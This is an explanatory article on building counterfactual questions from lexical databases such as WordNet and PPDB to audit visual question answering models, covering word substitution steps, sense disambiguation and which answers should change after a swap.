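# Counterfactual questions from lexical databases as a test of multimodal models

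## What is a counterfactual question, and what does a lexical database add?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Given a photograph of a brown horse and the question "What color is the horse?", a model should answer "brown". Some models compose the answer freely, while others pick it from a fixed list of candidates. A question may require recognising an object, naming its colour, classifying the scene, counting, judging the relative positions of objects, or applying common sense. The models used for this task are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering* (Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou, 2023) lists aids for visually impaired people and self-driving cars among the applications.

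Researchers usually score a VQA model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of images, questions and reference answers. A high score is ambiguous because a model can answer some questions correctly without using the image. If most bananas in the training photographs are yellow, "yellow" is a good guess for any question about a banana's colour, as long as the test photographs resemble the training ones. VQAv2, a widely used collection, weakens such shortcuts by pairing the same question with similar images that call for different answers. *What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) explains that another collection, VQA-CP, shifts the answers between training and test, so that a model trained on photographs of yellow bananas is tested on green ones. Both remedies rely on the choice of images and answers, so neither tests what a model would do if a word in the question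 were different.

Stoikou and colleagues found a case in which the wording alone seems to have determined the answer. They tested ViLT, a vision-language model from 2021, which answered "brown" for the photograph of the horse. When they replaced "horse" with "zebra" in the question and kept the same picture, the model answered "black and white", although the picture contained no zebra. They suspect that the model relied on an association from its pre-training. This one answer does not prove that "brown" was also a guess, but it shows that a model can produce a confident and plausible colour from the question alone. A benchmark with only the horse question would have recorded just the correct answer.

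Changing a word in a question and comparing the two answers is a way to audit a model as a black box, without using its weights or internal activity. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates the logic with an experiment on people. Researchers sent university faculty identical résumés for a job as lab manager, under the name "John" or the name "Jennifer", and the faculty tended to favour John. Since nothing else had changed, the researchers could conclude that the name mattered without knowing how the faculty reasoned. The same logic applies to changing a noun in a question about a photograph. This method works on any model that accepts an image and a question, whereas methods that analyse a model's attention patterns depend on knowing its architecture. However, it shows only which word made a difference, not how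 the word affected the answer.

### One word changed

A counterfactual question is a question from a dataset (the original question) with one word or phrase replaced or deleted, which the auditor then asks about the same image. Stoikou and colleagues illustrate the idea with "Do you see the white small dog?" and a set of variants:

| Change to the original question | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|
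| Synonym for "small" | Do you see the white tiny dog? |
| Synonym for "see" | Do you watch the white small dog? |
| Broader term for "dog" | Do you see the white small canine? |
| Narrower term for "dog" | Do you see the white small labrador? |
| Sibling of "dog" (a noun under the same broader term) | Do you see the white small wolf? |
| Colour close to "white" | Do you see the beige small dog? |
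| Colour far from "white" | Do you see the black small dog? |
| "Dog" deleted | Do you see the white small? |

The two colours come from a separate scale of distances between colours. The other replacements come from WordNet, a lexical database of English.

Replacing "small" with "tiny" makes a question counterfactual in its wording, even though the swap supposes nothing false about the scene and the two questions ask for practically the same information. The dataset's question contained "small", and the auditor wants to know what the model would have answered had it contained "tiny". On that reading, the label "counterfactual" fits every row of the table, and Stoikou and colleagues apply it to all of them. They even give synonyms as an example of the minimal change in meaning they want. This usage fits less well with Shukla's definition of a counterfactual as a version of an input that differs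 in a few semantically meaningful concepts while all other attributes stay fixed, because a perfect synonym would change the word but not the concept.

Calling a question counterfactual also does not imply that its answer must change. If the picture shows a small white dog and no wolf, the answer should still be "yes" when "tiny" replaces "small" in the question, but it should change to "no" when "wolf" replaces "dog".

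### Two other meanings of "counterfactual"

Some benchmarks contain questions that require a model to suppose something untrue. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical pair: "Is there a red sandal here?", where the answer is yes, and "Would there be a red sandal here if all shoes were removed?", where the answer is no. The pair comes from C-VQA, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built by adding imagined premises to existing questions. In their best-known example, one of the cats is on a television screen, and the model has to say how many cats there would be if the television were off.

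To answer the sandal question correctly, a model must find the sandal in the image, treat it as a kind of shoe, work out what removing it would change, and report on the scene that would remain. The white-dog variants, by contrast, are ordinary questions about the picture as it is. The auditor's comparison is counterfactual, but the model doesn't have to imagine a different scene. Zhang and colleagues found that some 2023 models lost up to 40% on their counterfactual questions, but that loss may come from failing to reason through a premise, so it is poor evidence about how a model reacts to "canine" in place of "dog".

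A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that alters a model's output. Shukla traces its use in machine learning to Wachter and colleagues, who proposed a way to find such changes without access to a model's internals. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan, a counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have approved it had the applicant's income been slightly higher and everything else the same. To find one, you start with the desired output and look for the nearest input that produces it. An auditor asking a counterfactual question instead changes the word first and then sees what the model answers.

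Stoikou and colleagues blur this distinction somewhat. They describe making the smallest feasible change that will produce a different response, and they call the patterns they observe explanations. But in their procedure, "smallest" means closest in meaning in WordNet. They do not search for the smallest change that alters the answer, and in many of their examples the answer stays the same. For instance, ViLT located a cat on a bed, and did the same when the question said "feline".

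### What WordNet records

A person can think of the new word, a language model can propose it, or a program can draw it at random. It can also come from a lexical resource, which is a database or ontology that records relations between words or word meanings. A lexical resource is especially useful because the auditor knows how the new word relates to the old one before the model answers.

WordNet began in 1985 as a project of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, presents it as a database for programs to use, unlike dictionaries, whose entries evolved for human readers. Its unit of meaning is the synset, a set of words that share one sense, so a word with several senses belongs to several synsets. In 1995, Miller counted more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses. About 17% of the words had more than one sense, and about 40% had at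 least one synonym. WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It leaves out the 300 or so prepositions, pronouns and determiners of English, so an auditor can look up a replacement for "dog" but not for "the" or "with".

"Dog" shows how the entries work. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the documentation of a Python toolkit for processing language, lists eight synsets for it. Seven are nouns, among them a cad, a frankfurter and an andiron (the metal support for logs in a fireplace), and one is a verb meaning to chase. The synset for the animal has three members, "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris", and a definition that mentions descent from the wolf and the existence of many breeds. A small part of the hierarchy around it looks like this:

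```
entity
└── ...
    └── animal
        ├── domestic animal
        │   ├── domestic cat
        │   └── dog (the same synset as below)
        └── ...
            └── carnivore
                └── canine
                    ├── wolf
                    ├── jackal
                    ├── fox
                    ├── hyena
                    └── dog, domestic dog, Canis familiaris
                        ├── corgi
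                        ├── poodle
                        ├── puppy
                        └── hunting dog
                            └── sporting dog
                                └── retriever
                                    └── Labrador retriever
```

A step up the tree leads to a hypernym, a broader term, and a step down leads to a hyponym, a narrower one. Both relations are transitive. A retriever is a kind of sporting dog and a sporting dog is a kind of dog, so a retriever is a kind of dog. The chain continues up to "entity", the root of all the nouns. "Dog" has fourteen hypernyms, most of which, such as "vertebrate", "organism" and "physical entity", would sound strange in a question about a photograph.

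Siblings are nouns with the same immediate hypernym, which a program finds by going one step up and one step down. Stoikou and colleagues give the example of "carrot" and "radish", which share the hypernym "plant root". Miller remarks that a noun usually has only one immediate hypernym, and such a noun has a single set of siblings. "Dog", however, has two. Under "canine" its siblings include the wolf, the jackal, the fox and the hyena, according to the WordNet source file from Princeton University (2011). Under "domestic animal" they include "domestic cat". Plain "cat" is not a sibling of "dog", because its synset is under "feline", and the nearest term that covers both cats and dogs is "carnivore". Whoever writes a program to replace a noun with a sibling therefore still has to decide how to handle nouns with more than one immediate hypernym.

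In the white-dog example, "labrador" fits the database less well than "wolf" does. Stoikou and colleagues call "labrador" an immediate hyponym of "dog", but Cavar (2017), in a WordNet tutorial, lists all 18 immediate hyponyms, which include corgi, poodle, pug, puppy and hunting dog but not labrador. In Princeton University's file, the Labrador retriever is four steps below "dog". It is still a hyponym, because the relation holds across intermediate levels. Anyone who repeats the procedure should expect other words, though. A program that descends a single step may return "corgi", but it may equally return "cur" or "Leonberg", which few people would use in a question about a photograph.

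Synonyms and antonyms also matter for tests of this kind. Synonyms are words that share a synset, such as "talk" and "speak". Antonyms are opposites, such as "wet" and "dry" or "rapidly" and "slowly". WordNet records antonymy between individual words, not between whole synsets as it does hypernymy. In NLTK, for example, the word "good" has the antonym "bad", but requesting the antonyms of its synset produces an error. Antonymy is especially important for adjectives and adverbs. It is patchy for nouns, and Miller notes that "leaf" has no antonym in the database. WordNet also records parts (a brim is part of a hat), manners of acting (to whisper is to speak in a certain way) and entailments between verbs (divorce presupposes marriage), but Stoikou and colleagues use none of these.

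With these relations, an auditor can sort counterfactual questions by type and score sibling substitutions separately from hypernym substitutions, which arbitrary substitutions would not allow. The lookup is also repeatable. If the WordNet version and the rule for choosing among candidates are fixed, the same original question always yields the same counterfactual question, and no human or language model has to write it.

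WordNet does not, however, show which sense of a word is meant in a given sentence. It lists both the animal and the andiron under "dog", and Miller called a means of telling from context which sense is meant an "unmet requirement". WordNet also contains nothing about the photograph. It records that wolves and dogs are both canines, but someone still has to look at the picture to find out whether a wolf is standing next to the small white dog.

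## How does a framework choose and insert the new word?

A lexical resource supplies words that could replace "dog", but a program also has to decide which word of the question to replace, identify the sense that word has there, choose among the candidates, and fit the chosen word into the sentence. A mistake at any step produces a bad question, and an auditor learns little from a model's answer to it.

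Stoikou and colleagues used WordNet and a scale of colours to choose new words for the questions they put to ViLT. In *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020) altered questions from VQAv2 to build VQA P2, a set of 36,175 questions with answers.

### From one question to another in seven steps

In the question "Are the dogs sitting on the bed?", the auditor might want to replace a noun with one of its siblings.

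1. Tag each word with its part of speech. "Dogs" and "bed" are nouns, so either could be the target.
2. Pick the target word. A fixed rule, such as "take the first noun", selects "dogs".
3. Find the sense. The program reduces "dogs" to its dictionary form, "dog", and chooses among the seven noun synsets that WordNet lists for it. In this question the animal is a better fit than the frankfurter.
4. Look up the candidates. In the part of WordNet shown earlier, the siblings of "dog" are the wolf, the jackal, the fox, the hyena and the domestic cat.
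5. Filter the candidates and choose one. If "jackal" and "hyena" never occur in the dataset's questions, a vocabulary filter removes them. Three candidates remain, and a further rule has to settle on one of them, say "wolf".
6. Restore the grammar. The original noun was plural, so "wolf" becomes "wolves". Articles may need attention too, since "a dog" would have to become "an animal".
7. Record the change. The record should hold both questions, the synset, the relation and the version of WordNet, so that somebody else can check or repeat the substitution.

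The counterfactual question is "Are the wolves sitting on the bed?"

This sequence combines the practice of the two frameworks with precautions that neither describes in full. Stoikou and colleagues process the whole question set for one part of speech at a time and require the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one. They mention no step for identifying the word's sense, and their examples suggest that they did not restore grammatical endings either. "Are the animals eating?" became "Are the acrodont eating?", which lacks the plural ending (an acrodont is an animal with teeth fused to the ridge of its jaw). "What says STAPLES?" became "What state STAPLES?", in which the verb looks like a noun because it has no "s". ViLT replied "New York", a sensible answer to a question about a state. Stoikou and colleagues attribute the changed answer to the verb's several meanings, but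 the missing "s" explains it at least as well.

Whitehead and colleagues instead start by compiling substitution rules, such as "car" to "automobile" or "wet" to "dry", and then search VQAv2 for questions that a rule fits. They discard rules that fit no question. They also discard any rule containing a word outside the vocabulary of the VQA data, because failure on an unknown word shows only that the model doesn't know the word. Stoikou and colleagues separate colours that occur in their datasets from colours that do not, but they describe no such check for other words, and "acrodont" and "felicitous" both ended up in questions.

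The effect of a swap also depends on where the word appears in the question. Swapping "open" for "closed" reverses the answer to "Is the window open?", but in "What's near the open window?" the adjective only helps to identify the window. Whitehead and colleagues therefore apply their antonym rules only to yes/no questions that begin "is the", "are the", "is this" or "are these". For these rules, they also use a word sense disambiguation program to determine which of the word's meanings fits the question, and they make the swap only if the word has the same WordNet sense there as in the rule.

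### Sources of candidates

Most research of this kind relies on Princeton's WordNet, which has barely changed in two decades. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond, who edit a successor called Open English Wordnet, date version 3.0 to 2006 and count only one maintenance release since, in 2011, which covered fewer words than its predecessor. Open English Wordnet has appeared in yearly editions since 2019, and its *Downloads* page lists an edition of 31 December 2025 as the latest. That edition's main change was to move proper nouns into a separate resource, Open English Namenet, although a "2025+" version keeps a selection of them. The 2024 edition had a new hierarchy for verbs with many new links, and the 2022 edition updated the entry for "tablet" to include the computer. The tablet update matters for questions about photographs, because a program that relies on the 2006 data would have to treat a tablet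 computer as a pill, a pad of paper or a slab of stone, and would choose the replacement word on that basis. The new editions also come in Princeton's file format, so older software can read them.

The Paraphrase Database, or PPDB, has a different origin. Lexicographers wrote WordNet, whereas a program extracted PPDB's more than 100 million pairs of phrases from translated texts. Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues, in *PPDB 2.0*, explain the method with "put in prison" and "incarcerated", which both line up with the German word "festgenommen" in an English–German collection and therefore count as possible paraphrases. The original score for such a pair estimates how likely a phrase e₁ is to turn into e₂ on a round trip through the foreign phrases f:

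p(e₂ | e₁) ≈ Σ_f p(e₂ | f) · p(f | e₁)

The example also shows how meanings change in translation, since "festgenommen" means "arrested". PPDB users need a way to separate good pairs from bad ones, and version 2.0 offers two.

The first is a better score. Pavlick and colleagues asked five people to rate each of 26,455 pairs on a five-point scale and fitted a statistical model to predict the ratings. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for version 1.0. The old ranking listed "embayments" as the best paraphrase of "berries" and "racks" as the third best. The new ranking begins with "strawberries", "raspberries", "blueberries" and "blackberries". Even so, most of the database is poorly suited to a test. When people rated the complete lists of paraphrases for 100 phrases from Wikipedia, only 16% of the ratings were 3 or higher, and 4% were 4 or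 higher. Whitehead and colleagues therefore set a minimum confidence score for their rules.

The second is a label for how the two phrases are related in meaning, which a program assigns to every pair. In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues found that in some pairs one phrase implies the other, as with "little girl" and "girl", and that some phrases even exclude each other, as with "nobody" and "someone". Whitehead and colleagues accept a pair only if the new phrase is equivalent to the old one or follows from it. So "berries" may become "fruits", because berries are fruits, but may not become "strawberries", although "strawberries" ranks highest. As a result, a substitution that VQA P2 classes as synonymous can replace a word with a broader term, which Stoikou and colleagues would class as a hypernym, so the categories of the two frameworks do not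 quite match.

PPDB has some advantages over WordNet here. Many of its entries are already plural or conjugated, and it contains whole phrases, so "performed in" can become "carried out within". But it has no hierarchy, so a framework can't use it to get from "dog" to "wolf" through "canine". Whitehead and colleagues also used WordNet for antonyms.

WordNet places red, pink and green alike under "chromatic color", so a program can't use that category to tell that pink is a milder replacement for red than green is. Stoikou and colleagues instead take the named colours in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and order them by the distance between their RGB values, the amounts of red, green and blue that make up each colour on a screen. They give the distance from violet to orchid as 6.16 and from violet to deep sky blue as 207.88. "Color Minimal" questions replace the original colour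 with a near one, and "Color Maximal" questions replace it with a distant one.

They do not state the formula, and straight-line distance, the obvious choice, gives different numbers. Matplotlib defines violet as (238, 130, 238), orchid as (218, 112, 214) and deep sky blue as (0, 191, 255), so violet is about 36 from orchid and 246 from deep sky blue. The order is the same, but repeating the procedure with a different formula could give a different nearest colour for some questions. By straight-line distance, the colour nearest to white is "snow". "Beige", the replacement in the white-dog example, was probably chosen because people use the word in questions. The names also need some editing before they go into a sentence, since "darkturquoise" appears as one word in a published question about how many glasses have wine of that colour.

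Finally, people can correct the lists by hand. CARETS and TaxonomiGQA, two sets of test questions about broader and narrower terms, use manually pruned noun hierarchies. Pruning removes obscure words such as "acrodont", but it takes some labour and relies on judgements that another team might make differently.

### Choosing the right sense

Finding the word's sense is the easiest of the seven steps to overlook. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and the synset for that sense has one other member, "commend". In "The travel agent recommends not to travel", the same verb means to push for something, and its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". A program that pools the synonyms of all senses can therefore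 produce "I highly urge it".

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined PWWS, which attacks a text classifier by replacing words with WordNet synonyms until the classifier changes its prediction. In 4,140 successful attacks on a model that sorts news items into four categories, PWWS had replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms of the old word in its intended sense, while 75.4% were synonyms of it in some other sense. About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. In one headline, "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides", and in the next line the article "A" became "amp".

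These percentages do not apply directly to visual question answering. PWWS searches for swaps that mislead a classifier, which probably favours odd words, whereas Stoikou and colleagues chose theirs without regard to ViLT's answers. The sense labels are also unreliable. Chiang and Lee obtained them with NLTK, which uses an algorithm from 1986 that counts the words shared by the sentence and the definition of each sense. For the sentence "I went to the bank to deposit money", NLTK's *Sample usage for wsd* shows the function returning WordNet's entry for a money box, while NLTK's reference page shows it returning the financial institution, presumably in another version of the software. Such a labeller will have misclassified some swaps in both directions, so the 20% is a rough figure, though the headline leaves little doubt that the problem is real.

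The same kind of error appears in the questions put to ViLT. "Do you see any motorcycle helmets?" became "Do you understand any motorcycle helmets?", and Stoikou and colleagues attributed the model's changed answer to a bias towards the word "see", though a person might well have changed their answer too. "Are there multiple vegetables on the plate?" became a question about vegetables on the "base", probably because home plate in baseball is a kind of base. "Is this a hot dog?" became "Is this a raging dog?" Choosing the right sense of "hot" would not have prevented this last error, because "hot dog" is a single expression. WordNet has an entry for it, which a program would have found by looking for multi-word entries before single words.

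Other automatic sources of candidates do worse. Chiang and Lee tested two of them on words that another attack had replaced. A word embedding represents each word as a point in space, so that words with similar uses lie close together, and the nearest points serve as candidates. BERT, a language model from Google, predicts which words could stand at a given place in a sentence, either with the original word hidden or with it left visible. For each word Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates and sorted them. The averages were as follows:

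| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best of the three sources offered a synonym in the right sense for only about one word in five. Synonyms were judged against WordNet, so a usable replacement that WordNet lacks counts among the "other words". But many of those words are unusable. In one headline, the embedding-based attack changed "Private Team" to "Privy Remit".

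Filtering the candidates afterwards does not fix this. Attackers commonly require a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and the new word. Chiang and Lee measured how well that similarity separates good swaps from bad ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly (0.98) but did poorly at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms (0.627). Measures of similarity between whole sentences hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms. A grammar checker also missed most of the errors, reporting an average of 0.97 per text after Chiang and Lee had corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs in each. The first remedy they list is to take word senses into account when using WordNet to replace a word.

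That advice has become much easier to follow. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published result of 2025 for a general language model was GPT-4o's 83.2%, about level with the best specialised systems. On a sample of 400 words from the same test, GPT-4o scored 82.5% and a human expert 91.25%. In the paper's own test of 4,861 words in context, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the right sense for 95.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 94.9%, differences too small to rank the three. Older specialised systems scored about 80% to 85%, and always guessing the most frequent sense scored 61.6%.

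Part of the rise comes from corrections to the answer key. The same answers from GPT-5.5 score only 85.4% against the test's original labels, many of which professional lexicographers have since overruled. Variants of GPT-5.5 picked out the labels for review, but the corrections don't seem to favour it much, since Claude Fable 5, which came out after that selection, gained almost as much from them.

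Philippov and colleagues caution that their test is easier than naming a sense unaided, because the models choose from WordNet's list. A program at step 3 has the same list, so this caveat matters little here. It matters more that the models saw up to six surrounding sentences, whereas a question about a photograph usually stands alone. The remaining errors mostly involve fine distinctions. On the items that the review had singled out as doubtful, three lexicographers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). If near-identical senses count as one, the best models reach 98.7%. Errors such as confusing a dinner plate with home plate should therefore now be rare, because those senses are clearly different. Philippov and colleagues also released a small model that disambiguates a million words for about 13 cents, with an accuracy of 87% to 90% depending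 on the labels. At that price, disambiguating one word in each of the 214,354 validation questions of VQAv2 would cost about three cents.

### How small is the smallest change?

Stoikou and colleagues describe their substitutions as "deterministic, optimal and controllable". "Optimal" here means that the new word is the closest to the original in WordNet. This is the smallest change only if words that are close in the hierarchy are also close in meaning.

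The term one link up in WordNet is often not a natural replacement. Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015) point out in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* that WordNet's links differ greatly in how much abstraction they involve. "Organism" is one link above "person" but eight links above "cat". A program that climbs a single link therefore turns "Where is the cat?" into "Where is the feline?", which is a little stiff, and "Is the person smiling?" into "Is the organism smiling?", which nobody would ask. Climbing further to find a natural word is also hard. When Vendrov and colleagues followed all the chains to the top, they obtained 838,073 pairs of a narrower and a broader term for 82,192 concepts, or about ten broader terms per concept.

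Replacing "person" with "organism" changes a question's meaning only a little but makes its wording bizarre. Every person is an organism, so if the person is smiling, an organism is smiling. Replacing "dog" with "wolf", which is two links away, changes the meaning more because no animal is both, but the question still sounds ordinary. If a model changes its answer at "organism", the auditor cannot tell whether it fails to connect people with organisms or is confused by the wording. A test of whether a model understands broader terms needs substitutions that change the meaning little and sound natural, and counting links guarantees neither.

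Going down the hierarchy raises a further problem, because a noun usually has several immediate hyponyms, all one link away. "Dog" has 18, and a measure based on links cannot rank them. Stoikou and colleagues do not say how they broke such ties. However, they replaced "animals" with "acrodont", "shirts" with "camise" and "motorcycles" with "minibike", and each new word comes first alphabetically among the old word's immediate hyponyms. The program may have taken the first item of a sorted list, which would give the same result every time but have nothing to do with meaning.

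Stoikou and colleagues concede that even an "optimal" synonym may be a poor choice in a particular context, though synonyms seem the safest substitutes. For example, "typical food" becomes "distinctive food". A framework could rank equally close words by how often people use them, or by scores fitted to human ratings, as PPDB does. Either ranking would probably have put a more familiar word ahead of "acrodont".

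### Repeating and controlling the procedure

The lookup is deterministic, as claimed, but the steps around it are less certain. For deletions, Stoikou and colleagues pick the noun at random, so two runs can remove different words from a question such as "Is the woman's hair tied back?" Fixing the random seed makes the choice repeatable, though still arbitrary. For replacements, they give no rule for questions with more than one noun. In the question about vegetables on a plate, they could just as well have replaced "vegetables".

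A more accurate word-sense step can make the procedure harder to repeat. NLTK's old algorithm always returns the same answer for a given software version. A commercial language model is far more accurate, but its provider may alter or withdraw it. Philippov and colleagues therefore store the model version, the date and every raw response with each result, and the same precaution works here. Once a team has published its finished pairs of questions, as Whitehead and colleagues did with VQA P2, other teams can test new models on identical questions without rerunning the generator. Only those who want to extend the set then need to be able to repeat the procedure.

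Even if the procedure is repeatable, an auditor who chooses a relation in WordNet controls only how the new word relates to some sense of the old one. To attribute a changed answer to that relation, the auditor must also keep the sense, grammar and familiarity of the wording the same. In one of Stoikou and colleagues' examples, "Are all the players wearing black shirts?" became "Are all the players wearing black garment?", and ViLT's answer changed from "no" to "yes". They conclude that the model generalises badly from particular clothes to clothing. But the new question is also ungrammatical, and "yes" could be correct if the players are wearing black garments other than shirts.

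## What answer should the model give after the change?

WordNet contains nothing about the photograph, so it cannot supply the answer to the new question. Whether the original answer still holds also depends on the form of the question. Replacing "dog" with "animal" preserves a "yes" to "Is there a dog?" but may not preserve a "yes" to "Are all the dogs asleep?" The expected answer, meaning the correct answer to the counterfactual question, is therefore the hardest part of the method to get right. If the auditor gets it wrong, the test counts a correct response as a failure.

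### Invariance tests and directional tests

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, while a directional test changes it in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction. Both terms come from CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. They adapted it from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where a tester may not know the right output for an input but knows how two outputs should relate. Some of their examples test programs that classify tweets as positive or negative. Replacing San Jose with Denver in a tweet to an airline should not change the classification, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive.

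*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) applies both kinds of test to VQA. Its suite has over 190,000 pairs of test items, and the items in each pair differ slightly in the question or the image. One invariance test changes "Do you see a green jacket?" to "Do you see any green clothes?", and one directional test asks whether a table is long instead of short.

Such tests can reveal errors even without a reference answer. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is the window open?" and "Is the window closed?", at least one answer is wrong. Synonyms are also easy to check, because the answer should stay the same. Most other substitutions are harder to check. Some have a predictable answer only if the original answer was "yes", others only if it was "no", and for some the auditor has to look at the picture.

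### Broader and narrower terms

Let D be the set of dogs in a picture and A the set of animals. Every dog is an animal, so D ⊆ A. The answer to "Is there a dog?" is "yes" exactly when D has at least one member, and two rules follow:

- If D is not empty, A is not empty. A "yes" for "dog" implies a "yes" for "animal".
- If A is empty, D is empty. A "no" for "animal" implies a "no" for "dog".

Neither rule works in reverse. A picture of only a cat contains an animal but no dog, so "yes" for "animal" doesn't imply "yes" for "dog", and "no" for "dog" doesn't imply "no" for "animal". Jimenez and colleagues therefore replace a word with its hypernym when the original answer is "yes", changing "Do you see a jogging woman?" to "Do you see a jogging person?" When the original answer is "no", they replace a word with a hyponym, changing "person" to "woman". The answer should stay the same in both cases.

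An adjective in front of the noun can break the rule. A green jacket is a green piece of clothing, but a large mouse is not a large animal. Changing the noun changes the standard for words such as "large", "small" and "tall". A program can avoid the problem by skipping questions in which such an adjective modifies the target word.

"All" reverses the rule for the noun that follows it. If all the animals in a picture are asleep, all the dogs are asleep, provided there are any. But a cat may be awake even if all the dogs are asleep. So a "yes" carries over from the broader term to the narrower one, and a "no" from the narrower to the broader, since an awake dog is also an awake animal.

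In "Are all the players wearing black shirts?", the rule depends on which noun is replaced. Replacing "players" with "people" follows the reversed rule, under which only a "no" carries over to the broader term, while replacing "shirts" with "garments" follows the ordinary rule, under which only a "yes" does. ViLT's "no" for shirts and "yes" for garments are therefore consistent.

"No" has the same effect as "all". If a picture contains no animals, it contains no dogs, but a picture without dogs may still contain cats. A bare "no" is also an ambiguous answer in English to questions such as "Are there no dogs in the picture?", because it can mean "no, there are some" or "no, there aren't any".

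For counting questions, the rule usually gives a limit instead of an exact answer. A picture with two dogs contains at least two animals, and a picture with three animals contains at most three dogs. The rule gives an exact answer only when there are no animals, because then there are no dogs. An auditor can still catch a model that counts three dogs and two animals in the same photograph, but has to count the animals to check an answer of "four animals".

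When a question uses "the", the effect of the change also depends on the picture. "Is the dog brown?" presupposes that one particular dog is under discussion. If that dog is the only animal in the picture, changing "the dog" to "the animal" should leave the answer the same, whether it was "yes" or "no". If there is also a cat, it is unclear which animal the new question is about. Changing "the animal" to "the dog" works only if the animal is a dog.

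Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) dealt with this when they built TaxonomiGQA for *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They excluded scenes that had more than 20 annotated objects or two objects with the same label. They then kept only questions that mention a single object, where that object shares no hypernyms with any other object in the scene. This rule excludes a question about a dog if the scene also contains a cat.

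All these rules assume the broader term applies to the object. WordNet places "bubble" under "ball", but a person who sees a soap bubble would probably say there is no ball. Qin and colleagues began with 1,216 nouns and removed 315, many because of odd classifications like this one or because their hypernyms were too abstract, such as "entity" and "conveyance". Jimenez and colleagues also reviewed the senses of their nouns by hand and compared them with a sample of images. They used only questions about whether something is in the picture, which avoids the complications of "all" and counting.

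### Antonyms

Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposites, contradictory and contrary. If two terms are contradictory, exactly one of them is true of a thing. "Open" and "closed" are usually contradictory for a window. Contrary terms can't both be true, but both can be false. For example, a man of average height is neither tall nor short.

With contradictory terms, the answer to "Is the window open?" determines the answer to "Is the window closed?" With contrary terms, such as "tall" and "short", only a "yes" to one question determines the answer to the other. A tall man is not short, but a man who is not tall may be short or of average height. An auditor who expects "yes" to "Is the man short?" after every "no" to "Is the man tall?" will mark some correct responses as errors.

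WordNet does not separate the two kinds of antonym, and Whitehead and colleagues give every antonym question in VQA P2 the opposite of the original answer. Their rules include changing "full" to "empty", and their example pairs "Are the buildings tall?" with "Are the buildings short?" A half-full glass is neither full nor empty, so the correct answer to "Is the glass full?" is "no", but the rule then gives "yes" as the answer to "Is the glass empty?", which is wrong. Jimenez and colleagues also expect opposite answers, although they first removed unintuitive antonyms by hand. It is safest to use contrary pairs only when the original answer is "yes".

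Even when two adjectives are contradictory, swapping them may not change the answer, depending on the form of the question. If a photograph shows one open window and one closed window, the answer to both "Is there an open window?" and "Is there a closed window?" is "yes". The answer to both "Are the windows open?" and "Are the windows closed?" is arguably "no". Whitehead and colleagues exclude "is there" questions but allow questions that begin with "are the".

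Colours behave like contrary terms. A dog cannot be both white and black, but it could be neither, for example brown. Neighbouring colours may not even exclude each other, which is why Jimenez and colleagues reject "tan or beige" as a choice of answers. So when Stoikou and colleagues replaced "white" with the nearby "beige", the expected answer depended on where a viewer would separate the two colours.

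### Deletions

Deleting an adjective usually has the same effect as moving to a broader term. Every brown dog is a dog, so a "yes" to "Is there a brown dog?" should remain a "yes" without "brown". If the original answer is "no", the new answer could be either "yes" or "no". This holds only when the adjective narrows the noun. Deleting "toy" from "toy horse" may leave a question about an animal that isn't there, and deleting "hot" from "hot dog" leaves a question about a dog instead of a food.

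In other questions the adjective picks out one object among several. "What's near the open window?" has a clear answer if only one window is open. Without "open", the question is still clear in a room with one window but ambiguous in a room with three. With three windows, the model could reasonably ask which one is meant or describe what is near each of them.

Deleting a noun can leave words that no longer form a question. "Do you see the white small?" has no right answer, although a person might guess what is missing. If the model gives the same answer before and after such a deletion, that may suggest it did not need the noun, but the auditor has no basis for marking the second answer correct or incorrect.

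### Siblings and absent objects

Siblings in WordNet do not always exclude each other. "Dog" and "wolf" do, but "corgi" and "puppy" are siblings because both are immediate hyponyms of "dog", and a young corgi is both. The wording of the question also matters. Because "dog" and "wolf" exclude each other, a "yes" to "Is this animal a dog?" implies a "no" to "Is this animal a wolf?" But a picture may show one of each, so a "yes" to "Is there a dog?" does not imply a "no" to "Is there a wolf?"

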